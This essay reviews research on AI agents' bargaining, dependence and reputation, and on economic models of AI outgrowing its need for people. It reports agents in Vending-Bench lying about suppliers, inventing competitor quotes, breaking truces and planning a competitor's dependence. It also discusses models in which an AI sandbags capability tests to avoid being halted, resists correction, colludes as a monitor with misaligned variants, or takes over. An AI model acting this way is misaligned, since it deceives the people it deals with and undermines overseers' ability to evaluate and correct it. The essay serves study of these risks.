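Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, did vary dependence. Two copies of a model crossed a board of 16 red, blue and green squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player had red chips, the other had blue, and each also had two green chips. A player that reached the goal got 20 points plus 5 for each chip it had left, and a player that didn't got nothing. The researchers told each player to maximize its own score.

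On 40 of the 80 boards, the red player could reach the goal alone but the blue player needed at least one red chip. Without help from each other, red would score 70 and blue would score 0. If red spends one chip on a step for blue, and blue spends two chips on steps for red, red finishes with 75 points and blue with 65, so both gain. In the main version of the game, where players could only promise to spend chips on each other's later steps, none of the six models achieved a gain for both players on any of these boards. Wyse and colleagues ran each model once per board, except GPT-4.1, which they ran five times.

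On average, the players failed to keep 32% of their promises, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, though some may have run out of chips. When players could swap chips immediately, both gained on 20% of the unequal boards. Some of the trouble therefore came from having to rely on a promise, or from the difficulty of planning a route that depended on one.

On the unequal boards, contracts enforced by a program raised the weaker player's average score by 68%, while the stronger player did not gain significantly. Wyse and colleagues suspect this happened because the models failed to spot profitable routes, not because the stronger player was generous. When the contracts covered points, which require no route-planning, the stronger player did use its position, and its ultimatums were associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points.

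A further test with GPT-4.1 comes closest to isolating the effect of dependence. The stronger player negotiated a net 12.9 points from the weaker one when both could see each other's chips, position and best path, but only 5.1 when neither could. The weaker player's need was the same in both cases, so the difference came from knowing about it. But the weaker player could also see that its partner did not need it, so it may have given in more readily. Hiding the information from one player at a time would show whose knowledge made the difference.

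Agents also seem to anticipate this kind of exploitation. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026), a seller decided whether to spend money adapting its product to one buyer before they agreed on a price, the same problem faced by the power plant built beside the coal mine. Of 5,194 sellers whose buyers could exploit the investment afterwards, only two invested. When a fixed-price option protected the investment from renegotiation, every seller invested. One seller adapted its product because it expected the buyer to use a renegotiable option, but the buyer let the option lapse and offered a price of 1, which the seller accepted. These were single encounters, so neither side had future business to protect.

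Buyers do worse when they have only one seller to deal with. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), making the seller a monopolist raised prices and reduced the rate of agreement by 3.3% in negotiations over one item and 8.8% in those over several. This is evidence that agents' behaviour changes with their partners' options, but economists would expect a monopolist to charge more, and the result doesn't show whether the seller would also cheat.

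### A competitor with empty shelves

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, gives agents more room to misbehave. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location and can email and trade with the others. The simulation builds on a single-player version, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes as a simulated year of ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers.

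When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock in one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%, according to Claude World. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Claude Fable 5 planned the dependence in advance. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its plan to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

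The markup alone is hard to judge. Noë would probably call it the market price of snacks for a shop that has none, as he does when a scarce cleaner fish bites more. The plan to create dependence and the lie about suppliers are harder to defend as pricing. But Andon Labs scores agents on profit, and the published accounts do not compare this behavior with how the same agent treats a competitor that has another supplier.

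Models from the same company differed a good deal. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that earlier Claude models had used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, whereas Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Power-seeking returned in the next model, Fable 5. The simulation gave the models much the same opportunities, so training must explain part of the difference.

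Several of these agents also invented alternatives to the deals they were negotiating. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also made up quotes from competitors, and it broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. An agent that can fake an alternative gets some of the benefit of having one, at least until the other side checks.

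### Do agents leave, and does it matter to them?

People cooperate more when they can change partners, but it is not clear that AI agents do. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents that had formed a group did not leave for a richer one on their own initiative, even when moving was free, though weaker models often moved if the richer group invited them. If agents stay whatever a partner offers, the possibility that they could leave does little to restrain that partner.

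The threat of refusal also fails if the agent it is aimed at does not adjust its behaviour. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in a game where they could contribute to a common fund, alongside scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a loss. No model stopped contributing altogether, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. A fixed habit of generosity benefits an agent's partners, but an agent with an equally fixed habit of cheating would keep cheating after its partners began to leave, and only its developer or operator could correct it.

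More reasoning does not guarantee cooperation either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models tended to free-ride in games where players contribute to a common fund, even when agents could choose an institution whose members could punish one another.

### Names that are easy to change

Merchants and financial advisers have reputations that follow them from one client to the next. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can create and end AI agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation to protect. An operator can also rename an agent that has cheated, or run many copies and sacrifice one.

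Suppose a trusted agent earns 2 more per job than an unknown one, and cheating a customer once brings in 30. If an agent with a new name needs ten jobs to earn trust, starting again costs it 20, so cheating is profitable. Cheating becomes unprofitable if earning trust takes 20 jobs, because starting again then costs 40. If ten copies of the agent share one record, and all lose their customers' trust when one cheats, even the ten-job delay costs them 200 in total.

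When an AI agent loses its reputation, the harm falls on its operator, who can then fix or replace it. An agent that will shut down after its task has no later jobs to lose, so reputation restrains it only as far as the operator controls it. And if every copy of a widely used model shared one record, customers could punish a single offence only by giving up the model everywhere. They might be as reluctant to do that as officials were to close one of the last big audit firms.

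Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that AI agents lack the registration systems that let people and companies sign contracts and sue one another. They describe two remedies. The law could require a registered person or company to answer for each agent's actions, although courts are reluctant to hold people liable for what they could not foresee. The law could instead treat agents as legal persons, with assets of their own that a court could seize.

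Hadfield and Koh also ask how long a bad record should last. A permanent blacklist would deter cheating but could exclude an agent over an accident. Agents may also be able to erase or falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which cooperation always breaks down if players who can manipulate their records stay in the market for a long time, but can sometimes survive if they stay for a moderate time.

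*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical basis for such records. A marketplace would sign a digital credential stating that an agent had completed a sale. The agent would keep the credential and show it to later buyers, who could verify the signature. Each agent would also have a lasting identifier that it could use on different platforms. To stop one person from posing as thousands, some transactions would require proof that a unique human stood behind the agent.

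An agent that holds its own credentials can show the good ones and leave out the rest. So buyers would have to distrust newcomers, or a registry would have to keep complaints that the agent could not remove. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators could revoke credentials, expel agents that break the rules and perhaps outlaw dealing with unregistered ones. These measures would make refusal collective, as the merchant guilds did. A public record alone might achieve little, since many financial firms hired advisers whose misconduct they could easily have looked up.

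### An experiment that changes only the alternatives

None of these experiments varies only how easily a partner can replace an agent. The monopoly test in *MERIT Feedback* comes close, but it measures bargaining, not cheating. Wyse and colleagues' boards differ in layout as well as in who needs whom.

A better test could have the model under study supply data to a scripted customer. In each round, the model could do careful work or save effort by guessing, and the customer would discover any guess two rounds later. The instructions, data and pay would be the same in every run, but a directory would list either no other suppliers, one or five. The customer would leave after two bad answers if another supplier was listed. If the model guessed more often when it was the only supplier, then the threat of refusal had been restraining it in the other runs. If it guessed equally often in every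 condition, something else explained how honest it was.

The same design could test the other conditions for refusal. In some runs, a contract would stop the customer from leaving, even with five other suppliers listed. In others, the supplier would immediately get a new customer whenever it lost one. The researchers would need about 200 runs in each condition, far more than five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cheating from 10% of runs to 20%.

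Tests should also include runs in which the other suppliers close halfway through. Partners such as Claude at the Pentagon became hard to replace only after a period of good service, and a model that behaves well while it has competitors may stop doing so once they are gone.

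## A bargaining model of AI that stops needing people

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak to ever make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought common humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain how people dealt with them. The creatures would keep their possessions only as long as people let them, and only kindness would protect them.

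People could end up like Hume's creatures if AI systems become far more capable than people. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that people and AI will keep needing each other, so that the relationship stays good for both. Biologists call such a relationship a mutualism. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when this hope would fail. In the model, people are one party and AI systems are the other, and the two divide one unit of resources.

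| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | Share of resources that people get (the AI gets 1 − *x*) | Set by bargaining |
| *s* | Productivity of resources in human hands | 5 (it was 1 before AI) |
| *x̄* | Sustaining share, which keeps human labour and institutions going | 0.1 |
| *κ* | Capability, the AI's output per unit of resources | 10 or 100 |
| *θ* | Independence, the fraction of its productivity the AI keeps without people | 0 to 1 |
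| *α* | Alignment, the weight the AI gives to people's payoff | 0 to 1 |
| *p* | The AI's bargaining power, from patience, speed or firm commitments | 0 to 1 |
| *δ* | Fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails | 0.5 |
| *γ* | Cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output | 0 unless stated |

People's payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of the resources. Before AI, they had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. When *s* is 5, they get the same payoff with a share of 0.2.

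The AI produces *κ*(1 − *x*) if people get at least the sustaining share, and only *θκ*(1 − *x*) if they don't. Its payoff is (1 − *α*) times this output plus *α* times people's payoff. Mohseni uses these preferences to summarize what AI systems reliably do and makes no claim about what goes on inside them.

### Worse off than before, and still agreeing

The 0.63 is people's no-interaction baseline, what they would have had if they and the AI had never met. Their disagreement point, what they get if bargaining fails, is (1 − *δ*) × 0.63, or about 0.32 in the example. The difference could come from a war or from the AI outbidding people for land and energy.

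Bargaining guarantees people only the 0.32. They would accept a deal worth 0.4 because refusing would leave them with less, but they would still be worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

A different model shows how much the outcome depends on this gap. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models agents that spend money on one another's products or on their own. If a powerful AI buys nothing from people, the money they spend on it never comes back, so people do better to stop buying from it and produce for themselves. Refusal protects people's baseline in that model because the AI can't take what they already have. Noë and Hammerstein also excluded force from their biological markets. Mohseni, by contrast, allows the AI to take things from people, or at least to outbid people for them.

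### When it is enough that AI needs people

Suppose the AI gives no weight to people's welfare, so *α* is 0. Without people, it could take all the resources and produce *θκ*. With their help it produces *κ*(1 − *x*), so a deal benefits it only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. The deal benefits people only if *x* is more than 0.2. Both can gain only if some share satisfies both conditions and is at least the sustaining share. In general this requires

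*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ),

where *x*ₕ is the share that restores people's baseline. In the example, *θ* must be below 0.8.

For instance, let *κ* be 100. If *θ* is 0.5, the AI could produce 50 alone, so it gains from any deal that leaves it more than half the resources. If *θ* is 0.9, it could produce 90 alone but would keep only 80 after giving people the 0.2 share they need.

Capability does not appear in the condition, because *κ* multiplies both what the AI gets with people and what it gets without them. An AI a thousand times more capable would still gain from keeping people well off if it depended on them enough. Making people more productive also makes the condition easier to meet. If *s* rose to 20, they would need a share of only 0.05, and the limit on *θ* would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, where the sustaining share becomes the constraint. But when *θ* reaches 1, nothing people do adds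 to the AI's output, and an indifferent AI loses by leaving them anything.

Even when a deal that benefits both is available, the two sides may agree on a different one. Mohseni uses a version of Nash's bargaining solution in which the agreement maximizes

(people's gain)^(1 − *p*) × (AI's gain)^*p*,

with both gains measured from the disagreement point. When *p* is one half, this is the ordinary Nash solution from the first section. A higher *p* shifts the agreement towards the AI. The table shows how much bargaining power the AI needs to push people below their baseline in the example.

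| Independence, *θ* | People fall below their baseline if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 or more | They are always below it |

The first row is surprising because an AI that could produce nothing without people might still leave them worse off than before, if it bargained strongly enough. As *p* approaches 1, people get the larger of their disagreement payoff and the payoff from the sustaining share. Here the sustaining share gives them 0.39, about three-fifths of what they had before AI. They keep working because refusing would give them 0.32. Cant expected stronger animals to push weaker partners to a similar point, just short of leaving.

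People can do better if several AIs compete to work with them. The AIs would bid up people's share to 1 − *θ*, where the winner gains nothing from winning. That would give people half the resources when *θ* is 0.5, but only a tenth when it is 0.9, which is less than they need. Competition between suppliers helped the Air Force a lot when it was buying engines, but it helps people less here because they are selling their help, which becomes less valuable to the AI as *θ* rises.

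### The cost people can impose

People may also have leverage because they can damage the AI if bargaining fails. This lowers the AI's disagreement point by *γκ*. A deal that leaves people above their baseline is then possible only if *x*ₕ is less than 1 − *θ* + *γ*. When *θ* is 1, such a deal requires people to be able to destroy more than a fifth of the AI's possible output. The relationship would no longer be a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

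Mohseni assumes that *γ* falls as capability rises. If people can destroy 10 units of output, they can destroy a quarter of what an AI with *κ* = 40 can produce, but only a tenth of what one with *κ* = 100 can. The assumption is reasonable when the amount of damage is fixed, but some kinds of damage grow with the AI's output. Cutting the power to a third of an AI's data centres would reduce its output by about a third, however capable it was. In that case, *γ* would fall only if the AI also got better at protecting its power supply, which is a further assumption.

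The threat must also be believable. People who relied on those data centres for medicine or banking would suffer from a shutdown too. Officials in the HSBC case dropped a much smaller threat because they feared the consequences.

### Which people are needed

So far the model has treated people as a single party. Suppose instead that two identical groups can each supply everything the AI needs from people. Each names the payoff it wants, and the AI deals with whichever asks for less. If one group asks for 0.6, the other can ask for 0.55 and be chosen instead, and they can keep undercutting each other until both ask for 0.32, their disagreement payoff. How much the AI needs the input makes no difference, because it can always get it from the other group.

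The German merchants in Bruges had a similar weakness, because the city could replace any one of them. They responded by refusing to trade as a group, and Mohseni likewise suggests that suppliers form a coalition to control the input together. The result also depends on each group being able to supply everything the AI needs. If the AI needed both groups working at full capacity, neither could undercut the other.

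Joint refusal no longer helps people once the AI can do without all of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how citizens could lose this leverage over their own government. States have needed people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. A government could replace one striking clerk, but usually not all of them at once. If AI took over administration, security and justice, protests would be less effective, elections might continue but mean less, and a government would have less reason to make democratic concessions or preserve civil liberties.

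Kulveit and colleagues compare such states to rentier states, which live on income such as oil money instead of taxes and tend to respond less to their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, makes the same comparison and argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about workers. But it exaggerates when it says that most citizens of rentier states, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. Both governments spend a good deal of their oil money on jobs and services for citizens. A state that doesn't need its people's taxes may be unaccountable and still generous, perhaps because its rulers fear unrest, which would be a form of *γ*.

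Some people would keep their leverage longer than others. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of the population controls the computing that the AI depends on. This elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until *θ* reaches 0.92, whereas everyone else needs an AI with an *α* of 0.81 when *θ* is only 0.5. Much of that gap comes from assuming that the others bargain less well and lose more from conflict. If they matched the elite in both, they too would need no alignment at *θ* = 0.5. Still, the example points to a risk in proposals to restrain AI by controlling the supply of chips. Whoever controlled the chips would have the leverage, and everyone else would depend on them for good treatment.

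### How much an independent AI would have to care

When *θ* is 1 and people can impose no costs, they stay above their baseline only if the AI gives weight to their welfare. In the example, leaving people a share of 0.2 costs the AI 0.2*κ* of output and gives people a payoff of 0.63. The AI does better by leaving it than by taking everything only if

*α* × 0.63 > (1 − *α*) × 0.2*κ*, which means *α* > 0.2*κ*/(0.2*κ* + 0.63).

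This minimum holds under any theory of bargaining. An AI with all the bargaining power would choose the share it liked best, so its choice would depend on how it values the last bit of resources it gives up. It would then need an *α* above *κ*/(*κ* + 1.84), where 1.84 is the rate at which people's payoff is still rising at a share of 0.2.

| Capability, *κ* | Least alignment that could be enough | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
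|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The minimum of 0.97 depends on the units used to measure the AI's output, so it can't be read as "97% aligned". If the unit were ten times larger, the AI with *κ* = 100 would have *κ* = 10, and the minimum would drop from 0.97 to 0.76 even though the AI was the same. In any fixed units, though, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows.

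That trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI gets more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes more valuable to it, without limit, compared with its value to people at their baseline. According to a well-known argument, more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. That supports part of the premise, but it doesn't show that each unit matters more as the AI gets more capable. An AI whose goal was to keep a city's water clean might need fewer resources as it improved.

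Mohseni tested how much the premise matters by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. About 42% of the combinations required an *α* of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, but none did when that value did not grow. In both versions, exchange alone was enough in about 37% of cases, and the rest needed some alignment. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities. But they show that an independent AI without insatiable goals may still have to care about people, though not nearly as much.

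A satiable AI might also have reason to resist correction. Mohseni shows that if people value the ability to correct the AI as well as their material comfort, they need it to be somewhat aligned even when its goal is bounded. An AI that expects correction to interfere with its goal will accept correction only if it cares enough about people, and the more effective the correction, the more it has to care.

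Training might also teach an AI to value some measurable stand-in for people's welfare instead of the welfare itself. The less closely the stand-in tracks their welfare, the less weight the AI effectively gives to helping them. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings, which rewarded GPT-4o for flattery, is a mild example. In the bargaining model, an AI with an *α* of 0.97 whose stand-in tracked welfare only half as strongly as it should would behave like one with an *α* of 0.94, which is too low for *κ* = 100.

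### Variants that keep more for themselves

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so an aligned AI may not stay typical. Mohseni supposes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant that leaves people a share of 0.2 keeps 0.8. A misaligned variant leaves people nothing, but monitors catch it with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources, so it keeps 1 − *σq* on average. It spreads faster than the aligned variant if *σq* is less than 0.2.

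If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take half the resources of each one caught, the variants keep 75% of their resources on average and die out. If monitors catch only 30%, the variants keep 85% and take over.

Using AI systems as monitors adds a tipping point, because misaligned monitors don't report misaligned variants. Suppose monitors would catch half the misaligned variants if every monitor were aligned. In the example, misaligned variants then die out if they start as less than a fifth of the population, but take over if they start as more. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

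One very well-aligned AI would not solve the problem, because it would give resources away while less generous AIs kept theirs and grew. Eventually it would be too small to support people by itself.

Mohseni counts any loss to a misaligned variant as a sanction, including the loss of customers. Partner choice could therefore keep restraining individual AI models even after people depend on AI as a whole. People could replace any one model but not all of them, as the medieval city could with its merchants. The Pentagon dropped Claude without giving up AI. But customers would have to notice that a variant was misaligned and have a better one to switch to.

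Mohseni's assumption about how variants spread doesn't describe today's market very well. Companies decide how many copies of a model to run, mostly according to what customers will pay for, and a model caught taking resources for itself would probably be replaced. So a model now spreads by pleasing customers and developers. This is a better kind of selection than the kind Mohseni assumes, though GPT-4o's popularity shows that it can favour behaviour that is bad for customers. The assumption would become more realistic if AI systems came to control their own money and computers.

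### Promises made before the balance shifts

People who foresaw this might stop AI from becoming independent while they still could. Suppose today's arrangement gives people a payoff of 0.8. A more capable AI could give them 0.95 and still have far more for itself, but once independent it would have no reason to give them more than 0.4. People would do best to halt its development, and both sides would lose the gains. A promise of 0.95 would solve the problem if people could believe it. The ruler who invited Italian merchants back to Tabriz had the same problem, since he could offer only a promise.

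A moderate amount of alignment can make this worse. Mohseni computed an example with many possible futures that differed in how independent the AI became and how much bargaining power it had. People halted development in 65% of these futures when *α* was 0 and in 86% when it was 0.8, even though both sides could have gained from continuing. Because the more aligned AI treated people better at first, they had more to lose by letting it grow stronger. These wasteful halts disappeared only once *α* passed about 0.995.

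People would have to bargain for any arrangement that binds an AI to future terms, so they are likely to get better terms while they can still halt development. The arrangement would also have to keep binding an AI that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it.

People must know how capable an AI is to use the threat of halting it. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then every capable AI that benefits from continuing, even an aligned one, has a reason to underperform in tests. In Mohseni's model, it underperforms if hiding its ability lowers its payoff by less than (1 − *η*)*V*, where *V* is the value it places on continuing and *η* is the chance that testers detect the hiding. If continuing is worth 10 and testers catch 30% of attempts, the AI hides its ability when doing so lowers its payoff by less than 7. Poor test results would then be weak evidence about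 capability, and people couldn't conclude that an AI was misaligned just because it had hidden its ability. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt should not depend on capability alone.

### What happened to other partners that were no longer needed

Some very unequal partners in biology have stayed together for a long time. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that usually supply its energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They have survived inside much larger cells for well over a billion years, but most of their genes have moved to the host cell's nucleus, so the host largely controls them. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction.

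Partners that are no longer needed can dwindle or disappear. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do the work it still relied on its mitochondrion for, and later lost the mitochondrion. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

Both cases fit the model, but neither closely matches people and AI. A mitochondrion can't organize or bargain, and horses had no say in whether farmers bought tractors. People can see a replacement coming and, for now, decide how quickly to adopt it. Horse numbers also partly recovered later, because people kept horses for riding and company. One could call that care, or a new kind of work that tractors can't do. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo have argued that new tasks for people may keep appearing as machines take over old ones,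 and Mohseni accepts that if they do, AI's dependence on people need not end.

Even a well-treated horse, like other domesticated animals, lives on terms its owner sets. People who hope for a lasting mutualism want to avoid that outcome.

### How far AI still needs people

Mohseni assumes that *θ* rises with capability; the model does not predict it. Either could be high while the other is low. A very capable AI might still depend on people to build chip factories and repair power lines, while a fairly simple system could run unattended for years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technical progress and leaving out how society shapes the use of technology. Laws, habits and professional rules could keep people in jobs that AI could do. But that would keep *θ* low only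 if AI couldn't manage without them. If people stayed only because a rule required it, the AI would lose little if they refused to work.

The best evidence so far concerns AI research itself. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck to its continuing over the next year. METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in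 October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that naively extrapolating from these findings would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

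But AI can speed up research and still depend on people to finish it. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of human work, done one hour after another, and AI takes over 50 of them and finishes them almost instantly. The project now takes half as long, but if people refused to do their 50 hours, it would never finish, and *θ* would be 0. It would still be 0 if AI had taken over 99 hours and could not do the last one. METR's estimate therefore measures how much AI helps people, not how much it could do if they stopped working.

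Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, looked more directly at what people still contribute. It found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, and that people remained involved even where parts of the work were becoming automated. Some of those people may only have been checking work that AI could have finished alone, so their involvement doesn't show how high *θ* is.

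A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next systems. His claim seems to conflict with the October report, but both could be true if AI gives a lot of help that the October measurements missed or that came after them, while people still do essential parts of the work.

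OpenAI's agents also perform unevenly. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, or running a trained model. OpenAI says people are still central to developing AI. All three companies therefore still seem to need their researchers, though for a shrinking part of the work.

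Those researchers may not have much leverage as individuals, since a company can usually hire someone else. And the companies measured only research and software. An AI that could do all of that work would still need chips, electricity and buildings, and Mohseni expects this dependence to end only when robots can run the whole supply chain for computing. A useful measure of *θ* would estimate, for each of these inputs, how much AI systems could still produce, and for how long, if people stopped supplying it.

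## Arguments that a dominant AI would still hold back

Mohseni's model implies that once an AI neither needs people nor fears them, only its concern for them can keep them as well off as before. Other writers think self-interest could restrain even a very powerful AI. The economist Henry Thompson makes the most ambitious case in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He imagines an AI that gives no weight to people's welfare and wants zinc, say to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI must buy it or steal it. Thompson weakens people's position in four stages and at each stage looks for a reason the AI would still hold back.

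### From punishment to payment in advance

In the table, the AI gains *S* by taking everything at once, *T* by taking a limited share, and *E* by buying. It can still take *s* after people have fled or cut their production, and it gets *I* by ignoring them. Its patience, *d*, is the value it puts today on a gain of 1 in the next period.

| People's position | AI's payoffs | The AI holds back if | What people then get |
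|---|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft, which leaves the AI with −*P* | *S* > *E* > −*P* | Theft costs people more than punishing it | A market price |
| They can flee to a rival AI | *S* > *T* > *s* > *E* | *d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T* | A limited loss every year |
| They are trapped, but the AI has a lasting stake in their output | *S* > *T* > *s* > *E* | *d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T* | A limited loss every year |
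| The AI deals with them only once | *S* > *E* > *I* > *s* | *d* ≥ *I*/*E* | A market price, paid in advance |

The first stage applies the three conditions for refusal to punishment. The AI steals if punishing it would hurt people more than the theft would. A similar fear held officials back in the HSBC case.

In the second stage, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival's territory. Suppose stealing brings the AI 10 once (*S*) and 2 a year afterwards (*s*), while skimming brings 6 every year (*T*). The AI then skims if *d* is at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. The idea comes from Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that local governments compete for residents who can move.

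Leaving is worthwhile here only because Thompson assumes that the rival takes less, perhaps because it has little use for zinc. People can leave only if an AI stronger than any government cannot stop them from moving their equipment. Bruges, with far less power, stopped the German merchants from leaving in 1377–78.

In the third stage, people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory gains from its prosperity, since he will be taxing it for years. The condition for restraint is unchanged, but *s* is now low because people who have lost everything produce less. People make no choices at this stage, so the threat of refusal does not restrain the AI. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expected a rival or a newer model to replace it soon would be impatient,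 however long it could in principle last.

The last stage draws on Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If people produce a surplus, an AI that meets them only once will steal it. So they produce just enough to live on and offer to make more if the AI pays first. If buying is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring them is worth 8, the AI pays when *d* is at least 0.8. A less patient AI ignores them, and they stay poor but keep what they have.

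This threat works only if the AI cannot force people to work, and Thompson does not explain why an AI this strong couldn't. The AI might also take back its payment once it had the zinc, unless people had already used the payment up. In the fourth stage, buying ranks above taking what is left, whereas in the second and third it ranks below. If the earlier ranking still held, the AI would never pay, though Thompson could reply that people living at subsistence leave much less to take.

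Thompson's payoffs imply that people do worst when they are trapped under an AI with a lasting interest in them, although he writes that their welfare worsens with each stage. A patient AI in the fourth stage pays people the market price, as in the first, and even those it ignores do better than those it taxes in the third.

### When the land is worth more than the people on it

From the second stage on, Thompson's argument depends on the AI wanting what people produce. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by leaving some tasks to others. An AI might prefer to use its computing power to design nanomachines and let people make the zinc.

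But people also occupy land and use energy. Suppose the AI could earn 7 a year from their land, instead of 2, by clearing them away. It gets only 6 by taxing them, so it would not hold back, however patient it was.

Patience could even make things worse. Suppose clearing the land and building on it cut the AI's first-year gain from 10 to 4, and the AI gained 7 a year after that. An AI with *d* below two-thirds would keep taxing people, while a more patient one would clear the land. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires enforcement, exit and patience all to fail. That conclusion holds only as long as the AI gains more from people's work than it could from the land and energy they use.

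Punishment would still work, because it doesn't depend on what people produce. But rival AIs would have no reason to take people in, and refusing to produce wouldn't threaten an AI that wanted only their land.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that is self-sufficient but harms people as a side effect, for instance by polluting. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to pay. But a self-sufficient AI has little use for anything they could offer as payment.

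### Surviving is not the same as doing well

Thompson claims only that catastrophe is "not a foregone conclusion", which is much weaker than claiming that people would do well. Olson's ruler leaves his subjects enough to keep them productive and takes the rest. Suppose an AI taxes people in the same way, and that they would produce 100 if untaxed but 1 less for each percentage point of tax. The AI collects the most at a rate of 50%, when people produce 50 and keep 25. They avoid catastrophe but have only a quarter of what they would have had untaxed.

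Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. An AI that owned people would provide food, healthcare and education if this raised their output, and it would avoid torture that lowered it. But it would have no such reason to avoid cruelty that raised output, or to look after people too old or ill to work.

### Rights to trade and own property

Thompson's AI takes people's property because no law can stop it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving weaker systems, for which courts still matter, the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They propose this because they think it would make people safer, regardless of whether AI can suffer.

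Under current law, companies own their AI systems and may shut down or retrain any that pursue the wrong goals. A capable AI with such goals would therefore have reason to attack first, and people who expected this would have reason to do the same. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
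| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, since it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down would help only under some payoffs. People might keep the AI working for them and treat it just well enough that it obeys. For this to work, the AI would have to get more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people would have to keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The total to divide must therefore exceed 4,000, so 5,000 would be enough but 3,999 would not. A treaty not to attack wouldn't work, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

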